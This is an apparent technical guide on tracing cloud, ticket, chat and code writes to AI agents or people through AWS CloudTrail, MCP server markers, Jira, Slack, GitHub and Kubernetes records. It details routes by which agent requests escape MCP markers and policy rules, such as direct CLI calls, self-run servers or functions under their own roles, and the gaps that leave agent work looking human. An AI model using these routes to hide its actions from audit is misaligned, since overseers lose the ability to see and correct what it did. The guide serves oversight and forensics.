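AWS's *Forward access sessions* describes the mechanism that the third step relies on. The forwarding service passes on the principal's identity, permissions and session details, combined with its own identity. AWS adds the markers after the caller sends the request, so the caller can't forge them. A company that runs its own MCP server can add labels to the server's sessions, but whoever controls the server's code chooses those labels.

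An agent can easily make a request without the markers, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. Many coding agents can run shell commands. If an agent runs AWS's command-line program or a script that uses Boto3, the request goes straight to the storage service with the developer's existing credentials, bypassing the AWS-run MCP server that would add the markers. Requests made through an MCP server that the company runs itself also lack the markers, even if the company downloaded that server from AWS's public code repository. Ruth's service calls AWS through Boto3, so its bucket change would not have had a marker.

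### Where the markers appear in CloudTrail

The markers exist for permission checks, and an analyst who searches a trail for `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` will probably find nothing. CloudTrail can copy some of a request's context into a field called `eventContext`, but only in an event data store configured to include it. According to AWS's *Enrich CloudTrail events by adding resource tag keys*, trails and Event history never contain the field. The page lists 22 context values that CloudTrail can copy, and neither marker is among them. This edition covers AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, so the list could differ elsewhere.

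When a request comes through one of AWS's MCP servers, the CloudTrail entry has the server's name in `invokedBy` (part of `userIdentity`), `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent`. The analyst should search on `invokedBy`, because a program that calls AWS directly could set its `userAgent` to `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` but can't set `invokedBy`.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent on whether the default settings capture these entries. The security blog post that explains the markers classifies requests from an MCP server as data events, which a company has to turn on. Its only example is reading a file, which would be a data event anyway. However, AWS also publishes a sample entry for adding a processing step to a computing cluster through its SageMaker Unified Studio MCP Server. That entry has the server's name in `invokedBy` and is categorized as a management event.

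Perhaps the servers differ, or the blog post is too general. If the blog post is right about the AWS MCP Server, the default logs would record a bucket policy change made directly but not the same change made through the server. A company can check this in its own account by adding a label to a test bucket through the server and seeing whether the default logs record it.

The same change to the bucket could leave quite different records, depending on the route:

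| Route | Principal | `invokedBy` | Source address |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS-run MCP server | The caller's role | The MCP server's name | The MCP server's name |
| Command line or Boto3 | The caller's role | Absent | The caller's address |
| Company's own MCP server | The role that server uses | Absent | That server's address |
| A function that the agent started | The function's role | Absent | The function's address |

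For a write made by the first route, through the AWS-run MCP server, the record identifies the server but not the machine that used it. The analyst has to get that machine's address from a separate entry for the tool call. With an ordinary command, she could look up the source address and perhaps trace it to a particular laptop.

### The AWS MCP Server's own log entry

In addition to the entry for the write, CloudTrail can record the agent's request to the MCP server. AWS gives an example with the event type `AwsMcpEvent`. Its main contents are:

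- the principal, the time and the address of the software that contacted the server
- the tool, such as `call_aws`
- an exact copy of the settings that the agent sent to the tool
- the tool's response, and whether it reported an error
- a session identifier, in `mcpEventDetails.sessionId`

CloudTrail records these tool calls as data events, so a company needs to turn on this logging before an incident. The tool's name may differ slightly from the one in the agent's own records because CloudTrail drops the prefix. For example, `aws___retrieve_skill` becomes `retrieve_skill`. Because the `call_aws` tool can run any operation, an analyst has to read the call's settings to tell whether the agent changed anything.

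Of everything in a cloud audit log, these settings come closest to showing what the agent requested. Other servers may record less. For example, AWS's sample for the SageMaker server shows asterisks in place of the tool's arguments and results.

The session identifier lets an analyst group an agent's tool calls. If the call that changed the bucket policy has the same identifier as six earlier calls that read the bucket's settings, she can see what the agent read before it changed the policy. The identifier belongs to the connection between the agent's software and the MCP server, and the model provider's logs may not contain it.

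AWS's sample entries for the resulting writes don't contain the identifier either, so the analyst has to connect a tool call with its write by comparing the principal, the time and the settings. She shouldn't rely on `sharedEventID` for this, because AWS defines it as a link between copies of one event in different accounts. In the SageMaker samples, the write's `sharedEventID` matches the tool call's request identifier, but those values are placeholders.

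Since June 2026, an agent has been able to use several accounts and roles in one conversation. In an example from AWS (2026), a developer has an agent update a function in one account and change a bucket policy in another. The agent's software now names a profile (a saved set of credentials) with each command. An agent can still choose the wrong profile, although AWS claims there is "no risk of commands reaching the wrong account".

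One task may now produce writes under several principals, so an analyst should search all the accounts the agent could reach. Those writes may not share a session identifier. The identifier in AWS's sample ends with encoded text that decodes to an account number and the word "developer", so it may depend on the principal.

The tool call may also be logged in an unexpected region. Classmethod's *AWS MCP Server has been announced for use in Preview at #AWSreInvent* describes a December 2025 test with the server configured for us-west-2, where the log entry appeared in us-east-1. Event history covers one region at a time, so a search in the region that holds the bucket could miss the tool call.

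If the agent's software connects through OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant an application access, CloudTrail also records when the user approved it and when AWS issued or renewed its tokens. These entries include an application identifier, which can help show which agent product the user connected. AWS suggests linking later requests to the sign-in through another context value, `aws:SignInSessionArn`. That value isn't on the list of 22 that CloudTrail can copy, so a company should check that its logs contain the value before relying on it.

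### Losing the marker after a function runs

An agent can also cause a change indirectly, which Pico argues in *AWS marked the agent traffic* removes the markers. In Pico's example, a company has a rule against deleting files through an AWS-run MCP server. The rule allows the agent to use the server to start a cleanup function, which then deletes a file using its own role. The rule doesn't stop the deletion because that request has no marker.

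Pico shows no test of this and is promoting a product that would fill the gap, but AWS's definitions support the argument. According to AWS's reference, `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` is present when an AWS MCP service uses a principal's credentials to make a request. In Pico's example, the MCP server makes the request that starts the function, so that request has the marker. The function's code then makes the request that deletes the file, using the credentials of the function's role, so neither part of the definition applies to that second request.

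AWS doesn't state this outcome for the MCP markers, but it does for an older value, `aws:CalledVia`, which is absent when a service acts under its own role. The claim is therefore very likely correct, but it is an inference. A company that depends on such a rule can check it with a function that deletes a test file. It should also limit the function's own role, because a rule based on the markers won't restrict what the function does.

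Pico expects the same from other services that run a customer's code under a separate role, such as build jobs and scheduled tasks. CloudFormation, which creates and changes AWS resources from a template, instead passes on the caller's identity for most resources, according to AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation*. If an agent uses the MCP server to update a template and CloudFormation then changes the bucket, the entry for that change should still contain the agent's principal. But `invokedBy` identifies the service that made the request, which would be CloudFormation, so the MCP server's name would probably be missing. It is unclear from the documentation whether the markers would still be in that entry.

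In both cases, the analyst has to work backwards from the write. If a function made it, she looks for a log entry from shortly before that shows what started the function, and checks whether `invokedBy` contains an MCP server. Starting a function is a data event, so that entry may not exist under default settings. If CloudFormation made the write, she looks for the template update.

### What a marker proves

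If the log entry for a bucket change has `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` in `invokedBy`, that is strong evidence that the request passed through AWS's MCP server with the credentials of the principal named in the entry. It doesn't identify the agent, because AWS lets any software that supports MCP use the server, and the value is the same for all of it.

A marker doesn't prove that a model was involved either. It records only that the request came through the server, although AWS describes the markers as separating AI-driven actions from human ones. An ordinary script with valid credentials could send the same request to the server without calling a model. That is probably uncommon, because a script can more easily call AWS directly, so a marker is still a good reason to suspect an agent.

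A missing marker is only weak evidence that an agent did not make a change. Suppose agents make 10 of every 100 changes in a company's cloud account, 4 of those 10 go through an AWS-run MCP server, and nothing else uses these servers. Agents then make 6 of the 96 changes without a marker. A missing marker would lower the chance that an agent made a given change from 10% to about 6%, which does not justify telling an employee that she must have made the change herself.

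AWS has retired the permissions that used to control access to the AWS MCP Server, such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, so rules that deny them no longer have any effect. A company that once blocked the server with such a rule therefore cannot assume that nobody used it.

A company can make a missing marker more informative by giving its agents separate roles and denying those roles any change that lacks the marker. The rule should also deny changes whose marker is false, because AWS's documentation is unclear about whether a direct request has a false marker or none. The AWS policy condition `BoolIfExists` with the value "false" covers both cases. Successful changes under those roles would have to come through the server, although the rule might also block some legitimate changes that CloudFormation makes for an agent. The rule would not cover a service like Ruth's, which uses a role that the security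 team never set aside for agents.

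## Recording writes in ticketing, messaging and code systems

Besides changing the bucket policy, Ruth's service edited a ticket, posted a message and opened a pull request. Suppose her company uses Jira for tickets, Slack for chat and GitHub for code. These products' audit logs often omit such writes because the logs are mainly for administrators, who care about sign-ins, permissions and settings. The writes appear in the ticket's history, the message itself and the pull request. Those records give an account name and the content of the change, but usually not the network address, client software or token. For these details, an analyst needs the audit log, and its more useful parts often require an expensive plan.

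### Tickets in Jira and ServiceNow

When an account changes a Jira ticket's priority, Jira adds an entry to the ticket's history with the time, the account, the field, and the old and new values. Comments are separate records with their own authors. The history comes with every plan and lasts as long as the ticket. To keep a record even if someone deletes the ticket, a company can set up a webhook, which sends a copy of each event to a server the company chooses.

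According to the history, Ruth raised the priority. To find evidence that she didn't do it by hand, the analyst needs the organisation audit log from Atlassian, which makes Jira. Atlassian's *View audit log activities* describes columns in the log for the actor, app, location and IP address. An edit from an Amazon IP address while Ruth was at her desk would suggest that software used her account.

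The company's plan determines whether the log contains that edit. Atlassian's *What activities does the audit log include?* lists ordinary user activity in Jira, including API token and app activity, only under the Cloud Enterprise plan and Guard Premium, a security subscription. Guard Standard on its own covers changes to the organisation's settings but no activity in Jira. Atlassian keeps entries for up to a year, and a company that upgrades after an incident can't recover events from before the upgrade. *Manage event exclusions from your audit log* explains that an administrator can also exclude certain events, which Atlassian then stops storing. The analyst should therefore check the exclusions before treating a gap as evidence.

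She should also test the log by making an edit herself. In an undated Atlassian bug report, *Organization Audit log does not show Jira Issue / ticket events*, someone created a ticket, filtered the log for that action and found nothing. Atlassian closed the report as "Not a bug". The product may have changed since then, but a test takes only a few minutes. If the test uses an API token, the result also depends on the account. Atlassian ties API token entries to managed accounts, which are accounts on an email domain that the company has registered, so a contractor's token might leave no entry.

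Jira also has its own audit log for changes to settings and users, and an administrator chooses how long to keep it. Atlassian's *Audit activities in Jira* describes a known fault that leaves the username out of entries for changes to users and groups. If an agent added an account to a group, this log might not show who did it.

The organisation log is more helpful for installed apps. In a community post about the feature, Atlassian described entries that give the app's API call, the response code, and whether the app acted as itself or on behalf of a user. The response code lets an analyst separate successful edits from failed ones. Ruth's service uses her personal token and isn't an installed app, so the log would show at most an API token entry.

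Atlassian also labels some AI activity. *監査ログ アクティビティ データベース*, the Japanese edition of its list of audit activities, includes "Jira Work Item Generated AI Content". This label probably covers only Atlassian's own AI features, since Jira cannot detect that a model wrote the text Ruth's service submitted. Atlassian lists a user log for Rovo MCP, its MCP server for outside agents, under all plans. However, according to its page on viewing the log, organisations without Guard or an Enterprise plan will have no stored events, so a company on a cheaper plan should check whether its events are stored. An agent that calls the ordinary API with a token bypasses this labelling, as with AWS's MCP servers.

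ServiceNow divides its records similarly. Its audit table, `sys_audit`, stores the record, field, old and new values, user and time for each change to a table with auditing turned on. It doesn't store the network address. An analyst can look for that in the transaction log, which lists individual requests, but ServiceNow normally deletes those entries much sooner than audit records.

### Messages in Slack and Microsoft Teams

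Slack's audit log is available only on the Enterprise plan, and *Using the Audit Logs API* says that companies can't use it to monitor message content. The channel actions listed in *Audit Logs API methods & actions* include creating, renaming and archiving a channel, but not posting an ordinary message. The analyst therefore shouldn't expect to find the post by "support-helper" there.

She can get the message from an event feed, if the company set one up beforehand. The sample in Slack's *message event* includes the channel, the user, the text and a timestamp, `ts`, with six decimal places. It doesn't include an IP address or the client. The company's app can receive these events only for conversations it is party to, according to Slack's *Events API*. It also needs separate subscriptions for public channels, private channels and direct messages, according to Slack's *A message was sent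 to a channel*. If nobody added the app to the on-call channel, the feed won't contain the post.

The alternative is the Discovery API, which gives compliance tools access to messages and files across the organisation. According to Salesforce's *Use Discovery and Audit Logs APIs*, this access goes back to a workspace's creation. But Slack tracks edits and deletions only after the company enables the relevant retention policy. Until then, an agent could post a message and rewrite it, and the analyst would see only the later text. Collecting every message is also very intrusive. To investigate software, a company could store only the identifiers and times of messages that apps post, and look up the text when it needs to.

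Slack's *bot_message message* describes a post from an integration as having the subtype `bot_message`, a `bot_id` and a username. Older apps use this format. Posts from newer apps generally arrive as ordinary messages with a `bot_id`, so a search for the subtype alone will miss them. The analyst should search by identifier rather than name, because an app can choose its display name.

The audit log may still help her identify "support-helper". The entry for any app action the log covers includes the app's name, its permissions, the account that created the app, the address and the client. Slack's sample entry shows an app creating a public channel. If Ruth's service had ever created a channel, the entry would show Ruth's account, even though the log has no entry for the message itself. Slack also logs app installations, and the log can go back as far as March 2018.

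When Slack's own assistant, Slackbot, edits a shared document for a user, the log entry includes `acting_agent: Slackbot` and the channel and timestamp of a related message. An analyst may be able to read that message to find out what the user asked for. A separate action, `slackbot_ai_canvas_approval_bypassed`, records document updates that Slackbot applied without the usual approval preview, which is unusually direct evidence that a person didn't check the change. Neither marker applies to a company's own bot.

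In Microsoft Teams, a message's `from` field can identify a user or an application. Microsoft's Purview audit log can also record sent and edited messages, and usually keeps the entries for 180 days, but coverage varies with the licence and the way software sends the message. A company should therefore post a test message by each route its software uses and check which entries appear.

### The names on a code change

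A pull request on GitHub can involve four names, and only two of them come from a credential that GitHub has checked.

| Name | Who sets it | In the pull request from Ruth's service |
|---|---|---|
| Commit author | The software that makes the commit | Ruth |
| Committer | The software that makes or later rewrites the commit | Ruth |
| Account that pushed the commit | GitHub, from the credential | "build-bot" |
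| Account that opened the pull request | GitHub, from the credential | "build-bot" |

The author and committer are text in the commit. The service uses Ruth's name because she copied the Git settings from her laptop, but she could have entered anyone's name. The author and committer can also differ for innocent reasons. For example, when a developer reorders a colleague's commits, the developer becomes the committer and the colleague remains the author. GitHub also records who merged the pull request, which may be a different account from either.

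The pull request shows who opened it, but to find out who pushed the commits, the analyst needs the push event from the audit log or a webhook. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields that an event can have:

- `actor`, the account that acted
- `hashed_token`, `token_id` and `token_scopes`, which identify the token and its permissions
- `programmatic_access_type`, the type of token or key
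- `user_agent` and `oauth_application_id`, for the client and the application
- `actor_is_agent` and `actor_is_bot`

If the four programs behind "build-bot" each have their own token, the hash can separate them. GitHub introduced the hash and the access type in a 2023 beta, according to its *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023). The last two fields may not be in every export, since GitHub has also published a version of the list that omits them from the same entry. An analyst therefore can't assume that a missing flag means a person acted. GitHub also leaves out network addresses unless an owner turns them on.

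Splunk, a log analysis software company, says in its guide to collecting GitHub data that GitHub keeps Git events such as pushes for seven days, while the audit log interface returns three months of other events by default. If the bucket investigation starts two weeks after the change and the company hasn't exported the log, the analyst may never find out which token pushed the commit.

GitLab uses the same Git data, so its author and committer names are no more reliable. But when a company creates a token for a project or group, GitLab creates a separate bot user for it, and the token's writes appear under that user. Audit events generally require a paid plan, and streaming them requires the most expensive one.

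### The same write by four routes

The table shows the name that each product would normally give for a write, depending on how Ruth or her software made it.

| Route | Jira ticket history | Slack message | GitHub pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth in a browser | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth |
| A program with its own user account | That account, which looks like any other user | That account | That account, such as "build-bot" |
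| An installed app acting as itself | The app | The app's bot, with a bot ID | The app, with `[bot]` after its name |
| An agent with Ruth's token | Ruth | Ruth, possibly with an app ID | Ruth |

An agent using Ruth's token produces almost the same record as Ruth does. In Jira and GitHub, the analyst may be able to tell them apart by the token, address or client in the audit log. Slack's audit log doesn't cover the message, so there the analyst depends on an app ID in the message itself.

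GitHub adds `[bot]` to the names of installed apps, but "build-bot" is just the name someone gave an ordinary user account. `actor_is_bot` might not be true for it, so a company should keep its own list of such accounts.

If an agent operates Ruth's own browser on her laptop, even the audit logs won't distinguish its writes from hers, because they will show her address, client and session. The analyst would need process records from the laptop.

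### What signatures and co-author lines prove

A signed commit proves that the signer had access to a private key and that nobody has since changed the commit, including its names and message. GitHub's "Verified" label also shows that the key belongs to a particular account. None of this shows who wrote the code. If a developer's laptop signs commits automatically, a coding agent on that laptop will produce signed commits in the developer's name. When someone merges through GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit it creates, so the label proves only that GitHub made that commit.

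A co-author line is text at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". Coding agents often add one, and it is good evidence of an agent because people have little reason to fake it. But developers can remove it. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace the line with any text and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn it off. The editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for adding Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. The share of commits with such a line can therefore jump from one month to the next even if agent use stays the same.

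Merging can also remove the co-author line. Many teams squash a pull request, which combines its commits into one new commit. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes on GitHub, notes that co-author lines from the original commits may not survive, depending on how the new commit message is put together. An analyst should therefore check the commits inside the pull request as well as the one on the main branch.

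In commits from GitHub's cloud coding agent, Copilot is the author and the person who assigned the task is the co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). With Claude Code, the person is usually the author. An analyst who assumes that the author is the person and the co-author is the tool would therefore confuse the two in Copilot's commits.

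Copilot's commits also have an `Agent-Logs-Url` line, which links to the agent's session log. GitHub calls this a permanent link, but squashing the commits could presumably remove the line, just as it can remove a co-author line.

### GitHub's own records of Copilot

According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the audit log labels Copilot's actions with three fields. `actor_is_agent` is true, `user` identifies the person who started the work, and `agent_session_id` is the session's ID if the event came from one. Enterprise owners can view 180 days of these events. If a pull request has all three fields, an analyst can establish within minutes that an agent made the change and who instructed it.

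GitHub can also provide the model calls. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announces a feed of prompts, responses and tool calls, including those from several code editors. When an agent runs on a vendor's platform, the customer usually has a record of only the write, and the feed partly fills that gap. The preview is for companies that manage their GitHub accounts centrally or have GitHub keep their data in a chosen region. Each record has the user, the time in milliseconds and the text, which is cut off if the record would exceed 1 MB.

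The listed fields don't include `agent_session_id`, so an analyst may have to match the feed to the audit log by user, time and content. The feed also contains whatever employees type to Copilot, so companies should restrict access to it as they would to any other store of prompts.

These records cover Copilot, but when Ruth's service opens a pull request as "build-bot", GitHub receives an ordinary request with a valid token and probably has no basis for setting `actor_is_agent`.

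### How researchers find agent-written code

Researchers who study coding agents have to identify the agents' work among millions of public changes, and a company with many repositories can use the same methods. The best-known dataset, *AIDev* (2026), contains 932,791 pull requests made by five agents in 116,211 repositories.

Papers differ slightly on how the dataset identifies agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists bot accounts, labels that agent platforms add to pull requests, and commit metadata. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which builds on the dataset, mentions bot accounts and branch name prefixes such as `codex/`. The prefixes are useful because bot accounts identify only some agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account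 of the developer who launched them.

All these methods depend on the agent leaving a mark, and different agents leave marks in different places. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for agents' commits and compared the results with AIDev:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found in the archive |
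|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Claude Code appears to be rarely used if you count only pull requests, as does Codex if you count only commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to how people use the tools. Codex and Cursor mostly submit pull requests that developers squash, which removes the agent's name, while Claude Code commits directly. The two columns cover different periods, but even when Khosravani and Mockus limited the Claude Code comparison to AIDev's period, AIDev missed 79% of the repositories that the commit search found.

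An independent count shows the same pattern. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, searched GitHub in October 2025 and found about 2.7 million commits with Claude Code's usual email address but only 20,700 matches for its branch prefix. For Codex, they found 2.1 million matches for its branch prefix but only 305 commits with its email address. They expect such detection rules to go out of date quickly and have started a shared repository for updates.

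Searching only for bot accounts can miss most of an agent's commits. For Claude Code, it found 28,154 of the 850,157 commits, or 3.3%. Most of the others had Claude in a co-author line or a "Generated with Claude Code" note. Configuration files such as `CLAUDE.md` can reveal more users, but they show only that someone set up the agent. In the 2026 part of the archive, 63.6% of the projects with Claude configuration files also had an identifiable Claude commit.

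The marks can also produce false matches. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples of the 2026 data by hand and found that all 92 matches on bot accounts were correct, as were 90.5% of 95 matches on message text and 86.8% of 38 matches on author names. Some of the false matches were commits by people named Claude. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author and co-author fields for "claude", among other names, and labelled 48,563 commits as agents' work. That total could also include commits by people named Claude, unless someone removed them.

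Branch prefixes have a similar weakness. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that 18.4% of the pull requests identified only by a `claude/` prefix came from branches where GitHub's general automation account made every commit. The study excluded these pull requests.

A name in a commit is also easy to fake. The rule in *Agents on the Patch Path* compares author names with a list of known bots but doesn't check the account with GitHub, so a developer could match it by typing `copilot-swe-agent[bot]` as the author. For a company, the account that pushed the commit is a better test. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) combines text that an agent is known to write with accounts that a vendor controls, because some agents use the developer's account and others quote each other's text. It identified 2,830,284 pull requests by agents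 with these rules. A company could sensibly copy this approach, as long as it records which rule produced each match.

### Why "not labelled" does not mean "human"

The datasets are least reliable when they label accounts as human. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) first identifies agents and bots, then counts every remaining account as human. Under that rule, a pull request that Claude Code opened in a developer's name would count as a person's work. The study also counts any account with "bot" in its username as a bot, which would mislabel a developer called Abbott, although the researchers checked a sample of accounts by hand.

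*Reviewing Beyond the Change* is more careful, counting a pull request as human only if its title, description and branch name show no sign of an AI tool, and leaving out cases that fit neither group. A pull request from an agent that leaves no sign would still be counted as human. According to Horikawa and colleagues, an earlier study found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% (about 330) of 6,618 AIDev pull requests labelled as human. That count would miss any agent pull requests without recognisable identifiers.

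In one reported case, the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request because he thought an AI had written it. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and no agent was named anywhere in it. The contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, but nothing in the repository could show who was right. A company should label changes like this "unknown".

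### Recognising unsigned commits by their content

Horikawa and colleagues also tested whether software can recognise an agent's commit after someone removes the marks. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, masked the agents' names, and trained several detectors to separate commits by five agents from other commits. They tested the detectors on repositories outside the training data, where 5.9% of commits had an agent's mark.

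The best detector scored a random agent commit higher than a random human one 85.9% of the time. Because agents' commits are fairly rare, most of the commits it flagged were still labelled human. In 1,000 commits, about 59 would be by agents. At the threshold the researchers chose, the detector would find about 29 of them and also flag about 59 commits labelled human, for a precision of 33%.

The true precision may be somewhat higher, because the "human" commits are those without a recognised mark. Some of the 59 apparent errors could therefore be unsigned work by agents, though nobody knows how many. Even if a third of them were, four in nine flags would still be wrong.

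The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for people. Among commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the best detector ranked Claude Code's commit above the human one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could defeat this detector by asking the agent to write short messages.

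The detectors also did badly on an agent they hadn't seen before. When Claude Code was left out of the training data, the best overall detector scored 52% on Claude Code's commits, which is close to guessing. An analyst should expect little from these detectors on Ruth's service, since nobody has trained one on it. A company could reasonably use such a detector to choose which unsigned commits to review first, but shouldn't cite its score in a finding as evidence that an agent wrote a commit.

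### The minimum to keep

A company with a limited budget should start by exporting GitHub's push events, because they are available for only a week. It should then set up webhooks for tickets and pull requests, because webhooks cost little and preserve the content of each write. Audit logs for Jira and Slack can cost much more and are most worth buying where agents use employees' tokens.

| System | Record | Fields to keep | Plan and retention |
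|---|---|---|---|
| Jira | Ticket history and comments | Ticket, account ID, time, field, old and new values | Every plan; as long as the ticket exists |
| Jira | Organisation audit log | Actor, app, IP address, API call, response code, whether the app acted for a user | Cloud Enterprise or Guard Premium for user activity; up to a year |
| ServiceNow | Audit table and transaction log | Record, field, old and new values, user, time, address | Auditing must be on for the table; the transaction log expires sooner |
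| Slack | Messages | Channel, `ts`, user, bot ID, app ID | Event feed or Discovery API; the company's message retention policy |
| Slack | Audit log | Actor, action, time, app and its creator, address, client, `acting_agent` | Enterprise; can go back to March 2018 |
| Teams | Messages and Purview audit log | Conversation, message ID, time, user or application | Depends on the licence; usually 180 days for the audit log |
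| GitHub | Pull requests and their original commits | Opener, branch, merger, commit hash, author, committer, full message, signature status | Every plan; normally as long as the repository exists |
| GitHub | Audit log, including pushes | Actor, time, token ID and hash, access type, client, address, agent and bot flags, session ID, `user` | Full logging needs Enterprise; seven days for pushes |
| GitLab | Merge requests, commits and audit events | Opener, merger, commit hash, author, committer, full message, acting user, address | Paid plan for most audit events |

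## Tracing a write back to a workload through its credential

CloudTrail attributes the bucket change to the role "support-tools". Several programs may be allowed to use that role, so the analyst still has to find out which one was using it at 10:42. She can usually do this by tracing the credential, because AWS normally makes a record when it issues a temporary one.

### From the write to the owner of the code

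The chain has four links, and each depends on a different record:

| Link | Record | What the analyst takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Write to credential | Audit log entry for the write | Principal, access key ID, start of the session |
| Credential to the caller that obtained it | Issuing record, such as an `AssumeRole` entry in CloudTrail | User, service account or cloud service that asked for the credential |
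| Caller to workload | Platform records, such as Kubernetes logs, function settings or a device inventory | Container, function or laptop that held the credential |
| Workload to code and owner | Build and deployment records | Code version, who deployed it, responsible team |

To use a role, a program asks AWS for temporary credentials, which include a new access key. CloudTrail's entries for the program's later requests usually omit the identity that requested those credentials. AWS's table of what CloudTrail logs after a user assumes a role lists the identity for later calls as "Role identity only (no user)". But the entry for the credential request contains both the caller and the new key's ID, so an analyst can find the caller by searching for the key ID recorded with the write.

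Companies can accidentally discard the records that show a credential being issued. AWS labels `AssumeRole` as read-only because it changes no resource, so a company that keeps only the log entries for changes, perhaps to save money, will lose these records.

When the write's entry has no key ID, the analyst can look for an issuing record with the same role and session name at the time given in the write's `creationDate`. If the caller and the role belong to different AWS accounts, she needs the copy of the issuing record from the caller's account, because it includes the user's name. The copy in the role's account may give only an account number and an internal ID.

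The chain is shorter for Ruth's function. The write's own entry can contain an `inScopeOf` field, whose `credentialsIssuedTo` value, according to AWS, identifies the resource that received the credentials. If that resource is Ruth's function, the analyst can go straight to the deployment records. The last code upload before 10:42 shows which version was running and which account uploaded it. If the account is Ruth's, the analyst at least knows to ask her.

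### A Kubernetes service that assumes an AWS role

Suppose Ruth later moves her service to Amazon EKS, AWS's hosted version of Kubernetes. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and each pod has a service account, which is its identity inside the cluster. EKS offers two ways to exchange that identity for an AWS role.

Tafani-Dereeper (2023) examined the newer method in *Deep dive into the new Amazon EKS Pod Identity feature*. A small AWS program on each machine in the cluster receives the pod's Kubernetes token, sends it to AWS and returns temporary credentials. AWS's software libraries request these credentials automatically, so Ruth would probably not need to change her code.

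If the service then changed another bucket's policy, the analyst could trace it as follows. The names are made up.

1. The entry for the write contains the role "support-tools" and an access key ID.
2. She finds the `AssumeRole` entry that has the same key ID in its response. Its `invokedBy` field shows that the Pod Identity service made the request. Its tags give the cluster "prod", the namespace "support", the service account "ticket-helper", and the pod's name and unique ID.
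3. In the Kubernetes records, she finds the pod with that ID, the machine it ran on and the digest of its container image, which is a hash of the image's exact contents.
4. In the build system, the digest leads to a commit, and the deployment log shows that Ruth's team released it.

For the third step, the company needs an audit log or a regular inventory of its pods, because pods are short-lived and Kubernetes deletes a pod's record along with the pod. The company should store the image's digest as well as its name, because a name such as "ticket-helper:latest" can refer to different code the next day.

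Mitiga's *EKS Role Unchaining* (2024) describes the same lookup for the older method, IAM Roles for Service Accounts (IRSA). The issuing record for IRSA is an `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity` entry, which contains the namespace, the service account and the cluster's identity provider, but not the pod. The missing pod name hardly matters if copies of the same program share the account, but it matters more when unrelated programs share it or when two versions of the code run at once during an upgrade. Mitiga sells a product that automates these lookups, but an analyst can do them by hand for a single incident.

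With IRSA, the caller might not be a pod. Datadog Security Labs demonstrates that a person with the right permissions can create a service account token with one command. If someone requested a token that AWS accepts and exchanged it from a laptop, the issuing record would contain the same service account as Ruth's pod. The source address might reveal that the request came from the laptop.

Kubernetes' own audit log can also help. According to *KEP-4193*, a Kubernetes design document for these tokens, the log records each token's unique ID when Kubernetes issues it. The entry also shows who requested the token. For a pod's token, this is normally the Kubernetes software on the pod's machine, so an employee's name would suggest that someone created the token by hand. Mitiga doesn't list the token's ID among the fields in AWS's record, so the analyst may have to match the two logs by service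 account and time.

The lookup is more direct when an agent changes the cluster itself, for example by deleting a pod. The audit entry for that write contains the ID of the agent's token, so the analyst can search for the entry that recorded the token's issuance. If the agent used another token to request that one, she can repeat the search. Token IDs in audit entries became a stable feature in Kubernetes 1.32. Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage* shows a similar field for Google's hosted Kubernetes, with "JTI=" before the ID. It is safer to search for the ID alone, because the field names vary.

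Tracing a write to a pod leaves some doubt about who or what made it. Anyone with permission to open a shell in the pod can use its credentials, so the analyst should check the audit log for a shell session around the time of the write. Several containers in the pod may also use the same service account.

### Values the platform sets and values the workload chooses

AWS callers can attach a session name, session tags and a source identity to a role session. All three can help identify a workload, but the workload itself sometimes supplies them.

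Every role session has a name. Pod Identity creates one from the cluster's and pod's names, such as "eks-cluster-pod-with-a-eca0" in Tafani-Dereeper's test, and AWS names the sessions for its EC2 virtual machines. But a program that calls `AssumeRole` itself has to provide the name and can choose a misleading one. By default, AWS would let Ruth's service call its session "nightly-backup".

Session tags are key-value pairs. Pod Identity attaches six by default, according to AWS, and they stay attached if the pod uses its role to assume a role in another account. An administrator might turn them off because tags count towards a size limit. The analyst should check that the Pod Identity service opened the session before she relies on the tags, because another program that is allowed to tag its sessions could add a `kubernetes-pod-name` tag with any value.

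Even a genuine EKS tag can show that a pod called "ticket-helper" received the credentials, but whoever deployed the pod chose that name. This is another reason to trace the image digest.

AWS suggests that companies running their own MCP servers tag their sessions with labels such as `AccessType: AI`, which appear in the issuing record, and then find the resulting writes by session name. However, its sample code names every session "mcp-server-session", so separating the writes of two sessions open at once requires another field, such as the access key ID.

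A source identity is a string that identifies the person or application behind a session. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that nobody can change it during the session and that it carries over when the session assumes another role. In an example from AWS, a user called John assumes one role and then uses it to assume a second. His source identity is still "John", and AWS would refuse the second request if he tried to change it. CloudTrail includes the source identity in the log entry for each write in the session, so the analyst doesn't have to look up the issuing record.

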